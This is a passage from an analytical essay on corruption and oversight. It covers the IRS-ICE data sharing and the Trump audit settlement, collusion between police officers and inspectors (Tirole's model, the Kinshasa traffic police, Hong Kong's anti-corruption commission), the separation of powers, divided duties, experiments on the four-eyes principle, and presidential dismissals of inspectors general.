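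### Political use of the tax service

A president can order the people who run the tax service to audit a rival or leave a friend alone, without bribing anyone. Outside records don't prevent this, and they also give the tax service information about where everyone works and lives, which other parts of the government would like to use.

American law tries to limit both dangers. After Watergate exposed abuses of taxpayers' information under President Nixon, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, from sharing it with other agencies except under strict conditions. One exception covers non-tax criminal investigations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the requesting agency must ask in writing and supply the taxpayer's name and address, and the information may go only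 to officers "personally and directly engaged" in the case.

A 1998 law also makes it a crime for the president, the vice-president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. The ban does not cover the attorney general, who heads the department that would prosecute violations. A self-interested employee would weigh the penalty for not reporting a request against what an angry president could do to his career.

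The secrecy rules were tested in 2025, when the IRS agreed to share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds and deports people in the country illegally. The acting head of the IRS resigned over the agreement, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*, but it went ahead. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received 47,289, all sent to a single ICE employee.

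For about 90% of these, the IRS had matched a name and a taxpayer number without checking the address that ICE supplied. According to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, any five- or nine-digit number in the address field was enough, even if it wasn't a real postcode. The IRS admitted in February 2026 that some of ICE's entries had been incomplete, including some that read "Unknown Address", and estimated that this affected less than 5% of the addresses it had disclosed.

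The federal appeals court in Washington has ruled twice on the IRS sharing taxpayer data with ICE. In February 2026 it refused to block the agreement, because the law allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a valid request. On September 8 it upheld an order against the procedure the IRS had actually used, which didn't require ICE to give an address or limit who received the answers. The court warned that officials who knowingly disclose tax information illegally face "steep civil and criminal consequences", as FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports.

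A judge in Massachusetts has separately barred ICE from using the data it already holds. At an October 7 hearing on the government's appeal, the appeals judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it seek nearly anyone's tax records (Manganis, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). The first order against the IRS came in November 2025, months after the agency had begun sending addresses to ICE. A court can forbid ICE to use the addresses, but it's hard to check what people do with information they have already seen.

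The other dispute began in January 2026, when President Trump and two of his sons sued the IRS for 10 billion dollars over a leak of his tax records. The Justice Department settled in May. IBTimes UK's *Special Privilege Revealed as IRS Halts Decades of Mandatory Presidential Tax Audits* reports that the settlement "forever barred and precluded" the IRS from auditing returns that Trump, his family and their businesses had already filed. The New York Times estimated that ending the audits could save Trump about 100 million dollars.

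A settlement is normally a bargain between opponents, but here the president was suing agencies he controlled. Former federal judges asked the court to examine the settlement, and on July 13 Judge Kathleen Williams declared the audit protection void because the two sides had never really been opposed. Trump appealed. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, told senators that the protection covered only claims open at the time of the settlement, not future returns.

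On September 29 an appeals court declined to suspend the sanctions Williams had imposed. It noted that the sanctioned people had offered no evidence that the lawsuit and settlement were not collusive (Scripps News, *Appeals court rejects bid to block sanctions*). A month later the government asked the same court to reverse her order against citing the settlement (Glover 2026, *Gov't Urges 11th Circ. To Lift Sanctions Over Trump-IRS Deal*).

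## Police: inspecting the inspectors

A police officer and the inspector who checks on him may not have opposing interests. Most forces investigate their own members, so the inspector may have trained with the officer or may need his help later. The inspector may also want a share of the officer's takings.

### What a bribed inspector does to deterrence

Suppose that inspectors examine half of all corrupt acts and always discover the truth. If every inspector is honest, the detection probability is 50%. If a share q of them let the officer off, it falls to 0.5(1 − q). By the wage formula, an officer who can take a bribe of 1,000 then needs a premium of 1,000 when no inspector is corrupt, 1,500 when 20% are, 9,000 when 80% are, and 19,000 when 90% are. The premium rises faster as corruption spreads among inspectors.

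These figures assume that a corrupt inspector lets the officer off for free, but he will probably want money. An officer about to lose both his premium and his bribe would give up a good part of them to keep the rest. If the inspector charges half of what the officer would lose, meeting a corrupt inspector costs the officer half as much as meeting an honest one. The last column of the table takes this into account.

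| Corrupt inspectors | Chance of being reported | Premium needed if they charge nothing | Premium needed if they charge half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 40% | 1,500 | 1,222 |
| 90% | 5% | 19,000 | 2,636 |
| All | 0% | No premium is enough | 3,000 |

Even an inspectorate made up entirely of bribe-takers deters some corruption. *Corruption: A Review* (Mishra, 2004) makes the same point about a second officer who watches the first. His presence makes the first bribe less attractive even though he can take bribes too, so it can be worth hiring one corrupt officer to watch another.

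The last column is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the inspector waits until he has caught someone and then demands a large bribe. An officer who takes bribes every week could instead offer him a tenth of the proceeds to stay away, keeping 900 of every 1,000 and running no risk. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport what he found from paying him not to look. An inspector who gets a share also earns more when the officer takes more bribes, so he has a reason to encourage them.

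### Why the supervisor's report may be worthless

Jean Tirole published the standard economic model of this problem in 1986. His earlier, less formal version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), places a supervisor between the principal and the agent to report on the agent's work. One of its examples is an army, in which the high command relies on a colonel to report on his regiment.

In another example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer tests a sample. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived. If nobody can make secret payments, the principal can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a flat salary. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports many faults.

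Now suppose the worker can secretly pay the engineer. If a bad report would cut the worker's pay, the two can hide the faults and share the money he keeps. The engineer can always understate the number of faults, and the principal has no other evidence, so no salary or bonus can make the engineer's report informative. The principal is therefore better off not hiring him. A ministry that relies entirely on a police inspector's word is in the same position.

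The result is less extreme when the principal has some independent evidence, such as customers' complaints, or when the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it, as in the 1986 version of the model. In that version, the principal can buy the evidence from the supervisor. If a police officer loses a bonus of 1,000 when his sergeant reports a missed patrol, the force has to pay the sergeant at least 1,000 for the report. A bonus of 5,000 would give the officer a stronger reason to patrol, but the force would have to pay the sergeant at least 5,000. Tirole used this to explain why large organisations avoid strong incentives and rely on impersonal rules. If sergeants can forge evidence, such rewards also encourage framing, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

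Subordinates often secretly reward a supervisor with goodwill or favours rather than money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers, whom they had to work with every day, so superiors could learn little from the foremen. A police sergeant also depends on his officers, sometimes for his safety, and can return a favour over many years. Tirole therefore saw a benefit in short relationships, such as those of civil servants who move from post to post. But a newly moved sergeant knows less about the officers and the district.

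### A chain of bribes

An inspector who takes a bribe to protect an officer also commits an offence, and someone may catch him too. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra pointed out in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption* (1992) that earlier models had ignored this. When a policeman bargains with a suspect over a bribe, he has to consider that he may soon be negotiating a bribe to his own inspector.

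Inspection can fail to deter bribery if the inspectors also take bribes, as an example with invented numbers shows. A suspect faces a fine of 1,000, and he and the policeman agree on a bribe of half that, 500. There is a 50% chance that an inspector finds out, and the fine for taking a bribe is three times the bribe, or 1,500. If the inspector is honest, the policeman expects to lose 750, which is more than the bribe, so he refuses it. If the inspector accepts a bribe of half the fine, or 750, the policeman expects to lose only 375, so he takes the suspect's bribe.

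Whether an inspector takes a bribe instead of reporting what he finds depends on whoever inspects him. Everyone takes bribes if they all expect the next person up to do so, and nobody does if they all expect that person to be honest. The same fines and chance of inspection can therefore produce an honest force or a corrupt one. The fine would have to be more than four times the bribe to stop bribery in the corrupt force, but just over twice the bribe is enough when inspectors report what they find.

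In this example, one person at the top who is known to be honest would be enough to prevent bribery. The person below him would refuse bribes, and so would the next, down to the policeman. But if the person at the top takes bribes and nobody inspects him, corruption spreads down the chain in the same way. The result depends on everyone knowing what those above them would do, which seems hard to achieve in a large police force.

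Some officers do know, however. *A study on bribery networks with a focus on harassment bribery* (2022) recounts that when its author applied for a passport in India in 2007, the policeman checking the application revealed the existence of a bribery network and the size of the bribe it expected.

### Traffic police in Kinshasa

The best evidence on how a network like this operates comes from Kinshasa, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where researchers spent three years building trust with people in and around the traffic police. *The Real State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues, 2024) found that the agency's actual revenue was five times what it collected in fines. The rest came from a scheme that street officers, their managers and judicial police officers ran together.

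Each morning in Kinshasa, a station manager gave each team of street officers a quota of drivers to bring in. In return, the team could collect its own bribes on the street, according to a seminar abstract by Sanchez de la Sierra (2023). The officers stopped drivers at intersections, often on invented charges and sometimes by force, and took them to the station, where a judicial officer could threaten a formal charge unless the driver paid. *Kinshasa's Traffic Cops Run an Extortion Scheme*, an allAfrica article by four of the researchers, reports that station bribes made up 68% of the illicit revenue and street bribes the rest. Of the allegations against drivers, 82% were impossible for a third party to verify.

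The researchers worked with 160 people, some of them members of the force, to record more than 13,000 encounters between officers and drivers, along with what happened to 1,255 vehicles that officers took to the stations. According to an earlier version of the study, by Sanchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues (2022), the average daily quota was between 18 and 19 vehicles per team, and officers delivered between 17 and 18. About 11 of the drivers paid a bribe the same day, and fewer than two paid a fine. The average bribe was about 20 dollars and the average fine about 46, so a driver who had broken the rules saved money by paying the bribe.

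Managers in Kinshasa could monitor their officers very well when they wanted to. They could easily count the cars at the station, and officers nearly always met the quota. But the managers organised the corruption, so more supervision of this kind would only have brought in more bribes. Safeguards usually assume that a superior wants to stop corruption and lacks the information to do so.

The managers took most of the money at the station, partly because many drivers carried little cash and taxi drivers often had to get their vehicle's owner to come and negotiate. An officer who took a large bribe in the street also risked arrest by another authority. By the 2022 estimate, station staff each made at least 2,572 dollars a month from the scheme, which was 37 times a manager's official wage and far more than any pay rise a poor government could afford.

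Some drivers could protect themselves by phoning a powerful acquaintance, so higher officials did restrain the station managers, but only on behalf of people they knew. In the 2022 data, 23% of the drivers at the station had a protector, usually a senior security officer or a politician, and their bribes were 38% lower. Taxi drivers were a third as likely as others to have a protector, and they paid the most in bribes.

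In June and July 2015, the researchers tested how the quota affected the city. They asked managers to cut it by at least half for randomly chosen teams on randomly chosen days, and paid the managers for the bribes they would lose. With lower quotas, officers spent more time directing traffic. The researchers estimate that the scheme caused 40% of traffic jams at the city's main intersections. They call this estimate suggestive, and the 2022 version had put the figure at 65% for the intersections it studied. The scheme also gave drivers less reason to obey the traffic code, since officers could take them in even if they obeyed it.

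When the quota fell, the street officers did not make up the difference by taking more bribes themselves, and total illicit revenue went down. This suggests that anti-corruption efforts should target managers, as the researchers recommend, because if one street officer is punished, the manager can give the quota to another. They also recommend limiting judicial officers' discretion to charge people. They propose giving station officials a share of fines for genuine offences, but warn that this could worsen traffic.

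Some of the money was spent on police work, because the service seems to have lacked funds for fuel and phone calls. Even an honest manager might have struggled to run a station without bribes, so the scheme is weaker evidence about the officers' characters than it first appears.

Courts that are independent of the police can limit charges like those in Kinshasa. A rule that requires solid evidence makes it harder to convict an innocent driver than a guilty one, so an officer can extort less by threatening a false charge. Dharmapala, Garoupa and McAdams (2015), in *Punitive Police?*, object that such rules also make guilty people harder to convict, which gives a purely self-interested officer less reason to work. They think police work mostly attracts people who want to see wrongdoers punished. Such people accept lower pay and are less likely to take a guilty person's bribe, but they are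 too ready to arrest on weak evidence, so courts have to restrain them. The argument is plausible for some forces, but it doesn't help with officers who care only about money.

### Ways to make collusion harder

Sending two officers to do the same job separately can reduce bribery. Suppose that an offender faces a fine of 1,000, and that the state pays 600 to whichever officer reports him. With one officer, the offender can pay a bribe of 700 and both are better off. With two, he would have to pay each at least 600 to keep quiet, and the total of 1,200 is more than the fine. Mishra's review explains that overlapping duties of this kind can keep officers honest with smaller rewards. But the method works only if the officers don't trust each other enough to collude, because the state pays the 600 only once and two officers working together would gain more by sharing a bribe of 700.

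The economist Leonid Hurwicz considered the endless chain of inspectors in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* The chain can be finite if guardians guard one another. For example, if A inspects B, B inspects C, and C inspects A, everyone has an inspector. But the three can also agree to leave one another alone, and each will keep to the agreement as long as he earns more from it than from exposing his neighbour. The circle therefore needs something else to prevent collusion.

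In *Making Corruption Harder* (2018), Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang proposed varying inspectors' incentives at random and keeping each inspector's incentive secret from the people he inspects. Suppose a smuggler gains 500 from a shipment and loses 1,000 if a border officer reports him. The chance of detecting bribes is 50%, so an officer refuses any bribe smaller than his wage premium. If every officer has the same premium and the smuggler knows it, he offers slightly more. The premium therefore has to be 500 to make smuggling unprofitable.

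Now suppose the state tosses a coin to decide whether each officer gets a premium of 500 or nothing, and tells only that officer the result. If the smuggler offers a token bribe, half the officers take it and the other half report him, so he loses 500 on average. If he offers 500, every officer takes it and he loses the same amount. Smuggling no longer pays either way, and the average premium is only 250.

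This scheme can work even if all the officers are self-interested, because it relies on the smuggler's uncertainty about which of them are cheap to bribe. But a smuggler who uses the same crossing every week will learn which ones are, and the payroll clerk could sell him the list. The state would have to redraw the premiums often and keep the clerk honest.

Another approach is to change who hires the inspector. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative in 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of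 the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The auditors came from the same industry under both systems, so their reports changed because of the rules, not because of better recruits.

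The Gujarat trial is good evidence that people who lie under one set of incentives will tell the truth under another. But it changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment or central pay would have worked alone. It also relied on honest repeat measurements, which the researchers organised. A police force that copied the system would need someone else to organise these.

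### Hong Kong's outside commission

In the early 1970s, many Hong Kong police officers took part in organised bribery. Officers collected regular payments from gambling dens, brothels and drug dealers, and groups within the force shared out the money by rank. People compared the system to a bus that an officer could get on or run alongside, but should never stand in front of. The unit that investigated corruption was part of the same force.

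In June 1973 the Hong Kong police's anti-corruption unit was investigating Peter Godber, a British chief superintendent who had more than 4 million Hong Kong dollars, about six times his total police earnings. Given a week to explain his wealth, he used his police pass to bypass the airport passport check and flew out, eventually reaching England. Crowds protested, and the governor, Murray MacLehose, took corruption investigations away from the police. The Independent Commission Against Corruption opened in February 1974 and reported directly to the governor.

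Britain returned Godber in 1975 to stand trial, and a court jailed him for four years for taking 25,000 dollars from another officer who wanted command of a lucrative district. The corrupt force was selling senior jobs as well as protection, and the officer would presumably have recovered the money from the district's gambling dens.

Unlike investigators in the old police unit, the commission's investigators did not depend on police commanders for promotion. A 1971 law made it an offence for an official to have wealth he could not explain, which made bribery easier to prove when neither party would talk. The commission needed the attorney general's consent to prosecute, so a corrupt investigator could not threaten people with a trial on his own authority. Other staff looked for weaknesses in government procedures and encouraged the public to report bribes.

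By 1977 the commission was arresting police officers in groups, many of them over protection payments from a drug syndicate in Kowloon. On October 28, thousands of officers rallied against it, and some broke into its offices and injured five staff. Because the rioters were police officers, the government couldn't easily use the police to restore order.

MacLehose gave way a week later. He announced that the commission would normally not act on offences committed before 1 January 1977, unless the case was already well advanced, the suspect had fled, or the crime was especially serious. When some officers demanded more, the legislature held an emergency session and empowered the police commissioner to immediately dismiss anyone who refused an order. The protests ended, and in 1978 the government forced more than a hundred officers to leave.

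The amnesty was unfair to the people those officers had extorted, but it probably made the force easier to reform. Before it, an officer who had taken bribes for ten years had good reason to fight the commission even if he planned to stop, because it could still jail him for the past. After it, self-interest alone could have persuaded him to stop, since he could then keep his job and pension, and he had less reason to join a mutiny. The deal also depended on the government refusing to grant another amnesty, since officers who expected one could have kept taking bribes.

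Organised bribery in the force did not return on its earlier scale. Hong Kong changed in other ways in those years, and pay and public attitudes may have contributed, so the result can't be credited to the commission alone. Hong Kong also had a governor appointed by London, whom the local syndicates did not control and the officers could not bribe. In a country whose president takes a share of the bribes police collect, the same commission might achieve nothing.

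### Integrity tests and civilian review

In an integrity test, an undercover investigator gives an officer a chance to break the rules, perhaps by handing in a wallet full of cash or offering a bribe at a traffic stop. The tests don't rely on complaints, so they can detect bribery that benefits both sides. If one bribe offer in twenty comes from an investigator and every officer who accepts is dismissed, the detection probability is at least 5%. Raising the share to one in five cuts the premium needed to deter a bribe of 1,000 from 19,000 to 4,000.

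Undercover tests work only on officers who take money from strangers. *On the Governance of Corrupt Exchange* (Amani Lameke, Malukisa Nkuku and colleagues, 2023) found that some Congolese drivers and officers built relationships in response to long negotiations over bribes. An officer who accepts bribes only from drivers he knows will rarely meet an undercover investigator. Tests are more useful against extortion, since an officer who stops cars at random can't be sure who is driving.

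New York's police expanded their integrity testing in the 1990s, when the Mollen Commission found groups of officers protecting and robbing drug dealers. Few officers there have failed random tests, and a larger share have failed tests aimed at those already under suspicion. The low failure rate on random tests could mean that most officers are honest, or that they recognise the tests or are warned about them, for example by an investigator who plans the tests and sells the schedule. There is little good evidence that testing reduces corruption across a whole force.

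Civilian review boards bring in people who don't depend on the police for promotion. But they usually start from complaints, so they hear about violence and some extortion but very little about bribery. Many also have limited powers. New York's board investigates complaints about force, abuse of authority and rude or offensive conduct, but the police commissioner decides the punishment, and corruption cases go to the police department's own investigators.

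In Hong Kong, a committee made up mostly of private citizens reviews the anti-corruption commission's investigations, including those the commission wants to close. An investigator who takes money to drop a case therefore has to justify the decision to people outside his own office.

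## Separation of powers and divided duties

An official who can't act alone has to win over a colleague before he can steal. Constitutions apply this idea by dividing power between presidents and parliaments, and accounting rules by dividing work between clerks. Madison expected the ambition of each branch's members to check that of the others. Economists have since worked out when such checks work among officials who care only about themselves, and when dividing power makes theft worse.

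### When two bodies must agree

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) models politicians who want to take public money and voters who can dismiss them at the next election. In the model, elections reduce how much politicians take but don't stop them entirely. Dividing power between an executive and a legislature helps further if their interests conflict and every policy needs the consent of both.

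A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a ruler could take up to 100 a year from taxpayers, and he values money a year from now at 90% of the same sum today. Taking r every year is then worth r + 0.9r + 0.81r and so on, which adds up to 10r. He could also take all 100 at once and lose the election. He holds back only if 10r ≥ 100, so voters have to let him take at least 10 a year.

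If a president and a parliament can each draw on the treasury without the other's consent, each could grab the 100 − r that the other leaves, so each holds back only if 10r ≥ 100 − r. Each must therefore get at least about 9.1, or 18.2 together. Voters lose nearly twice as much as they did to one ruler, because they have to keep two politicians content. In an earlier version of the paper, Persson and colleagues warned that a badly designed separation of powers can hurt voters in this way, and called it a common pool problem.

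Voters do better if the president sets the size of the budget, parliament decides how to spend it, and each needs the other's approval. Parliament would pocket any surplus, so the president gains nothing from a bigger budget and could lose the election over it. He keeps the budget small, and the theft falls below 10. How far it falls depends on what each side would get if they failed to agree. Persson and colleagues add that a suitable division of powers can help voters find out what politicians know. For example, a president who wants a small budget has a reason to point out to voters that parliament's new road should cost half as much.

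This can work with dishonest politicians, but only if the president can't sell his consent. If parliament secretly offers him half of whatever he approves, the two act as a single ruler and take 10 a year between them. Collusion cancels the benefit of the good arrangement, but it would improve the bad one, because politicians who coordinate don't rush to take money before the other does.

### Regulators who each know half

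A bribe is harder to agree on when the official doesn't know what his silence is worth. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) used this to argue for splitting the supervision of a firm between two regulators, whom they assumed to be self-interested.

Suppose an electricity company can charge higher prices if its costs look high, so it wants to hide that its fuel and labour are cheap. Hiding one of these is worth 10 to the company. Hiding both is worth 50, because the state allows a much higher price when both costs look high. A single regulator who knows both costs can demand up to 50 to keep quiet, so the state has to pay him 50 for an honest report.

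If one regulator sees only the fuel bills and another sees only the payroll, the fuel regulator can't tell whether the company also has cheap labour to hide. He could demand 40, but a company with nothing else to hide would refuse. He can be sure of getting at most 10, and so can the payroll regulator. The state can then buy both reports for 20.

Laffont and Martimort's result holds only if regulators limit themselves to demands that the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. A regulator willing to risk refusal might demand 40. Two regulators who share what they know can also demand 50 together, as a single regulator would. A tax service could divide information in the same way by giving bank records to one office and customs records to another, but then neither office would understand a taxpayer's affairs well, and the service might miss evasion that a single inspector would have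 noticed.

### Party loyalty

The framers of the American constitution expected it to work without parties. In a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article, the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that parties had changed how it works. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* recounts that they challenged the standard view that the division between branches supplies the checks and balances. In a 2007 lecture, Pildes argued instead that the most important competition is between parties, according to NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*.

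A senator's career usually depends more on his party than on the powers of the Senate. When one party holds the presidency and both houses of Congress, its legislators often gain by protecting the president. The law still requires both branches to consent, but their interests no longer conflict, so one of the two conditions in Persson and colleagues' model is not met.

The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) describes members of Congress who defend its powers only when the other party holds the White House. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists well-known confrontations between Congress and presidents and argues that none would have happened under one-party control. These cases are weak evidence, because legislators may honestly agree with a president of their own party, and courts have sometimes blocked presidents regardless of which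 party controlled Congress. On the courts, New America argues that judges increasingly divide by party too.

If Levinson and Pildes are right, the power to check a government should go to the opposing party rather than to another branch. In Britain, an opposition member already chairs the House of Commons committee that examines public spending. An army's checks can fail in the same way on a smaller scale if its paymaster and auditor come from the same regiment or clan.

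### Why a ruler would respect the limits

A president who loses a vote or a lawsuit could ignore the result. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) asked what would stop the president if nobody above him can enforce the rules, and treated this as a problem of coordination among citizens.

In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one to stay in power. Suppose he takes 3 from one group, and a group loses 1 by resisting. If both groups resist, he fails and the victims keep their 3. If only the victims resist, they lose 4. The other group has lost nothing and would only lose 1 by resisting, so it stands aside. The victims expect this and give in. The ruler can also share some of the proceeds with the other group to secure its support.

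If the situation recurs, the group that is safe today may accept a loss of 1 to help, because it could be the victim next year and need help in return. But both groups have to agree on what counts as a violation, and groups with different interests tend to disagree. A written constitution can settle this by listing the acts that everyone should resist. The ruler then obeys the limits because he would otherwise lose office, so the limits are self-enforcing, meaning that nobody gains by breaking them. However, an alliance in which the ruler and one group exploit the other group can be just as stable.

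Weingast's main historical example is England in the 1680s. The Tories had supported the crown while it attacked their rivals, the Whigs. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties combined to replace him, and the settlement of 1689 specified what a king must not do.

Citizens may also not know how angry other people are. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006), each citizen judges the ruler mainly by their own circumstances, and a bad year may be due to theft or bad luck. People who rebel alone fail, so everyone hesitates. Citizens also have to rebel sometimes when the ruler has done nothing wrong, or the threat of rebellion won't deter him. Regular elections help because everyone can see when a ruler cancels one.

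Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, apply similar reasoning to milder punishments, such as refusing to do business with someone. They don't assume that a state can enforce the law or that people are inclined to obey it. Ordinary people then need both a common standard of what deserves punishment and a reason to punish others despite what they lose by doing so. A common standard doesn't reduce that loss.

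### Ordering, paying and recording

An army base that buys boots can have one officer order them, another pay for them and a third count them into the store. If a single officer did everything, he could order 1,000 pairs, accept 400, record 1,000 and share the money for the missing 600 with the supplier. When the work is divided, the paymaster compares the order, the invoice and the storekeeper's count before he pays, so he notices that 600 pairs are missing.

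This works because the theft is possible only if all three officers cooperate, whereas the nurse with undeclared cash income needed to bribe only one of several tax officials.

Suppose the missing boots are worth 30,000 and the detection probability is 50%. An officer acting alone would need a wage premium of 30,000 to make the theft unprofitable. Three officers who share the money equally would each need a premium of 10,000, so dividing the work doesn't reduce the total premium needed. But the army employs several officers anyway, and their ordinary premiums may add up to enough to deter the theft. Collusion probably lowers the detection probability, though, because a storekeeper who is part of the scheme will write down 1,000 pairs.

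A thief also has to propose the deal to his colleagues. If they are likely to report him, he may never dare to ask, so a few honest officers can protect a store without doing anything. If everyone is self-interested, he only has to offer each colleague more than they would get for reporting him.

Divided duties do little to prevent kickbacks on the price. If the ordering officer agrees to pay 80 for boots worth 50, the order, the invoice and the count still match. Dividing duties also does little if one colonel decides the promotions of all three officers, because the colonel can tell them what to sign.

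### Do pairs behave better?

Many companies and public offices require two people to approve a decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. Laboratory experiments give it surprisingly little support. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) applied the principle to the side that pays the bribe, as a company might by requiring two managers to approve a payment. It made no difference when participants played a bribery game once, but it reduced bribery when they played repeatedly.

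Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to make a decision together, increased corruption in a game between a firm and an official. In the messages the pairs exchanged before deciding, arguments for making the most money prevailed and concern for the people corruption would hurt dropped away, which may explain the increase.

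The strongest evidence that collaboration can encourage dishonesty comes from an experiment by Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi (2015). One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The partner saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported that number too. Both players earned money if the numbers matched, and higher matching numbers paid more. Honest players would match about 17% of the time, but the pairs reported a match about 82% of the time. People who rolled both dice themselves reported a match about 55% of the time. The pairs lied less when one partner's pay didn't depend on the numbers.

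The gender of the people in a pair may also matter. *Gender Differences in Honesty* reports that in another dice experiment, male and mixed pairs lied more than female pairs, though men and women who decided alone didn't differ much.

These players risked small sums and could not lose a job or go to prison, so the results may not apply well to a paymaster with a pension. They still cast doubt on the idea that adding a second person is itself a safeguard. But in most of the experiments both members of the pair gained from the same lie, whereas a paymaster on a fixed salary gains nothing from a false count of boots unless someone bribes him.

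### Watchdogs whom the president can dismiss

After Watergate and other scandals of the 1970s, Congress passed a law that put independent inspectors general into federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) describes them as nonpartisan officials who look for waste, fraud and abuse. There are now more than 70, and they cover the armed forces, federal law enforcement and the tax service.

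The president can dismiss many inspectors general, including those at the biggest departments. He must give Congress 30 days' notice and, under a 2022 amendment, detailed reasons for each dismissal. Officials tend to obey whoever can dismiss them, which is why the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* calls protection from removal perhaps the best way for Congress to make an official independent. These requirements protect inspectors general much less than a ban on dismissal without good cause would.

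On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general by a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". He did not give Congress notice or reasons. The inspectors' agencies cut off their access to computers and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, and eight of the inspectors sued.

Judge Ana Reyes ruled that September that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the eight watchdogs he had fired. She reasoned that he could dismiss them again after giving 30 days' notice, as CBS News reported in *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. The following month he dismissed the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, again without proper notice or reasons, according to Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*, a 2026 report for the campaign group Public Citizen. The rule wasn't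 self-enforcing, since the president had faced almost no consequences for breaking it.

Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders* reports that on June 29, 2026, the court ruled six to three that Congress could not protect the commissioners from dismissal at will. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reads the ruling as covering principal officers throughout the executive agencies. The court did not decide whether Congress could protect lower-ranking "inferior officers", and in a separate case it let members of the Federal Reserve's board keep their protection.

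The law lets the president dismiss inspectors for any reason he states, so *Slaughter* doesn't obviously settle whether he can ignore its requirement to give notice and reasons. By late July, both sides in the inspectors' case were preparing to ask Reyes for a final judgment. She has already ruled out reinstatement, so the inspectors can mainly hope for back pay and a declaration that the dismissals were illegal.

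Related cases could strengthen or weaken their position. In March 2026 the board that hears federal employees' appeals held that nobody, including Congress, may restrict the president's power to remove officials. A full federal appeals court is due to consider that question this autumn in a case about two immigration judges, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power*. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that a judge in New York took the opposite view, ruling that the Justice Department had illegally dismissed a prosecutor.

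There are serious reasons to let presidents dismiss inspectors. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, argued in the inspectors' case that officials become less accountable if the president can't remove them. Voters have no direct way to remove an inspector who takes bribes or does no work, but they can vote out a president who keeps him. This argument is weakest when the president or his appointees are under investigation.

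A self-interested inspector would learn from these dismissals to avoid reports that embarrass the president. Pasternak notes that Trump dismissed the inspector general of the US foreign aid agency one day after the inspector warned that staff cuts had weakened controls on aid money. Six of the eight inspectors Trump had appointed since January 2025 had earlier held political or policy posts under him. Between 2024 and 2026, staff numbers fell by 17% in the office that inspects the tax service and by 14% in the one that inspects the Defense Department. Some of this decline may reflect wider cuts in the federal workforce. Public Citizen is a critic of the administration, but the staff figures come from government data.

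Party loyalty explains only part of Congress's response. Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the committee's senior Democrat jointly asked Trump why he had dismissed the inspectors, but got no reply. Grassley later objected when the administration cut off funds for the inspectors' joint council, and the administration released some of the money. But the Republican-led Senate also confirmed replacements for the inspectors.

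Congress has its own auditor, the Comptroller General, who serves a fifteen-year term and whom the president can't dismiss. He can examine the executive's spending without fearing for his job, but he depends on Congress to act on what he finds.

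## Physical access and joint authorisation

A soldier who can't open the armoury can't sell its rifles, however much a buyer offers him. Pay, audits and inspections are meant to make theft not worth the risk, whereas a lock removes the opportunity. A lock therefore also works on fanatics and people acting under threat, whom losing a pension wouldn't deter. If only three people on a base of 500 soldiers have keys, the army needs to watch and pay a wage premium to those three rather than all 500.

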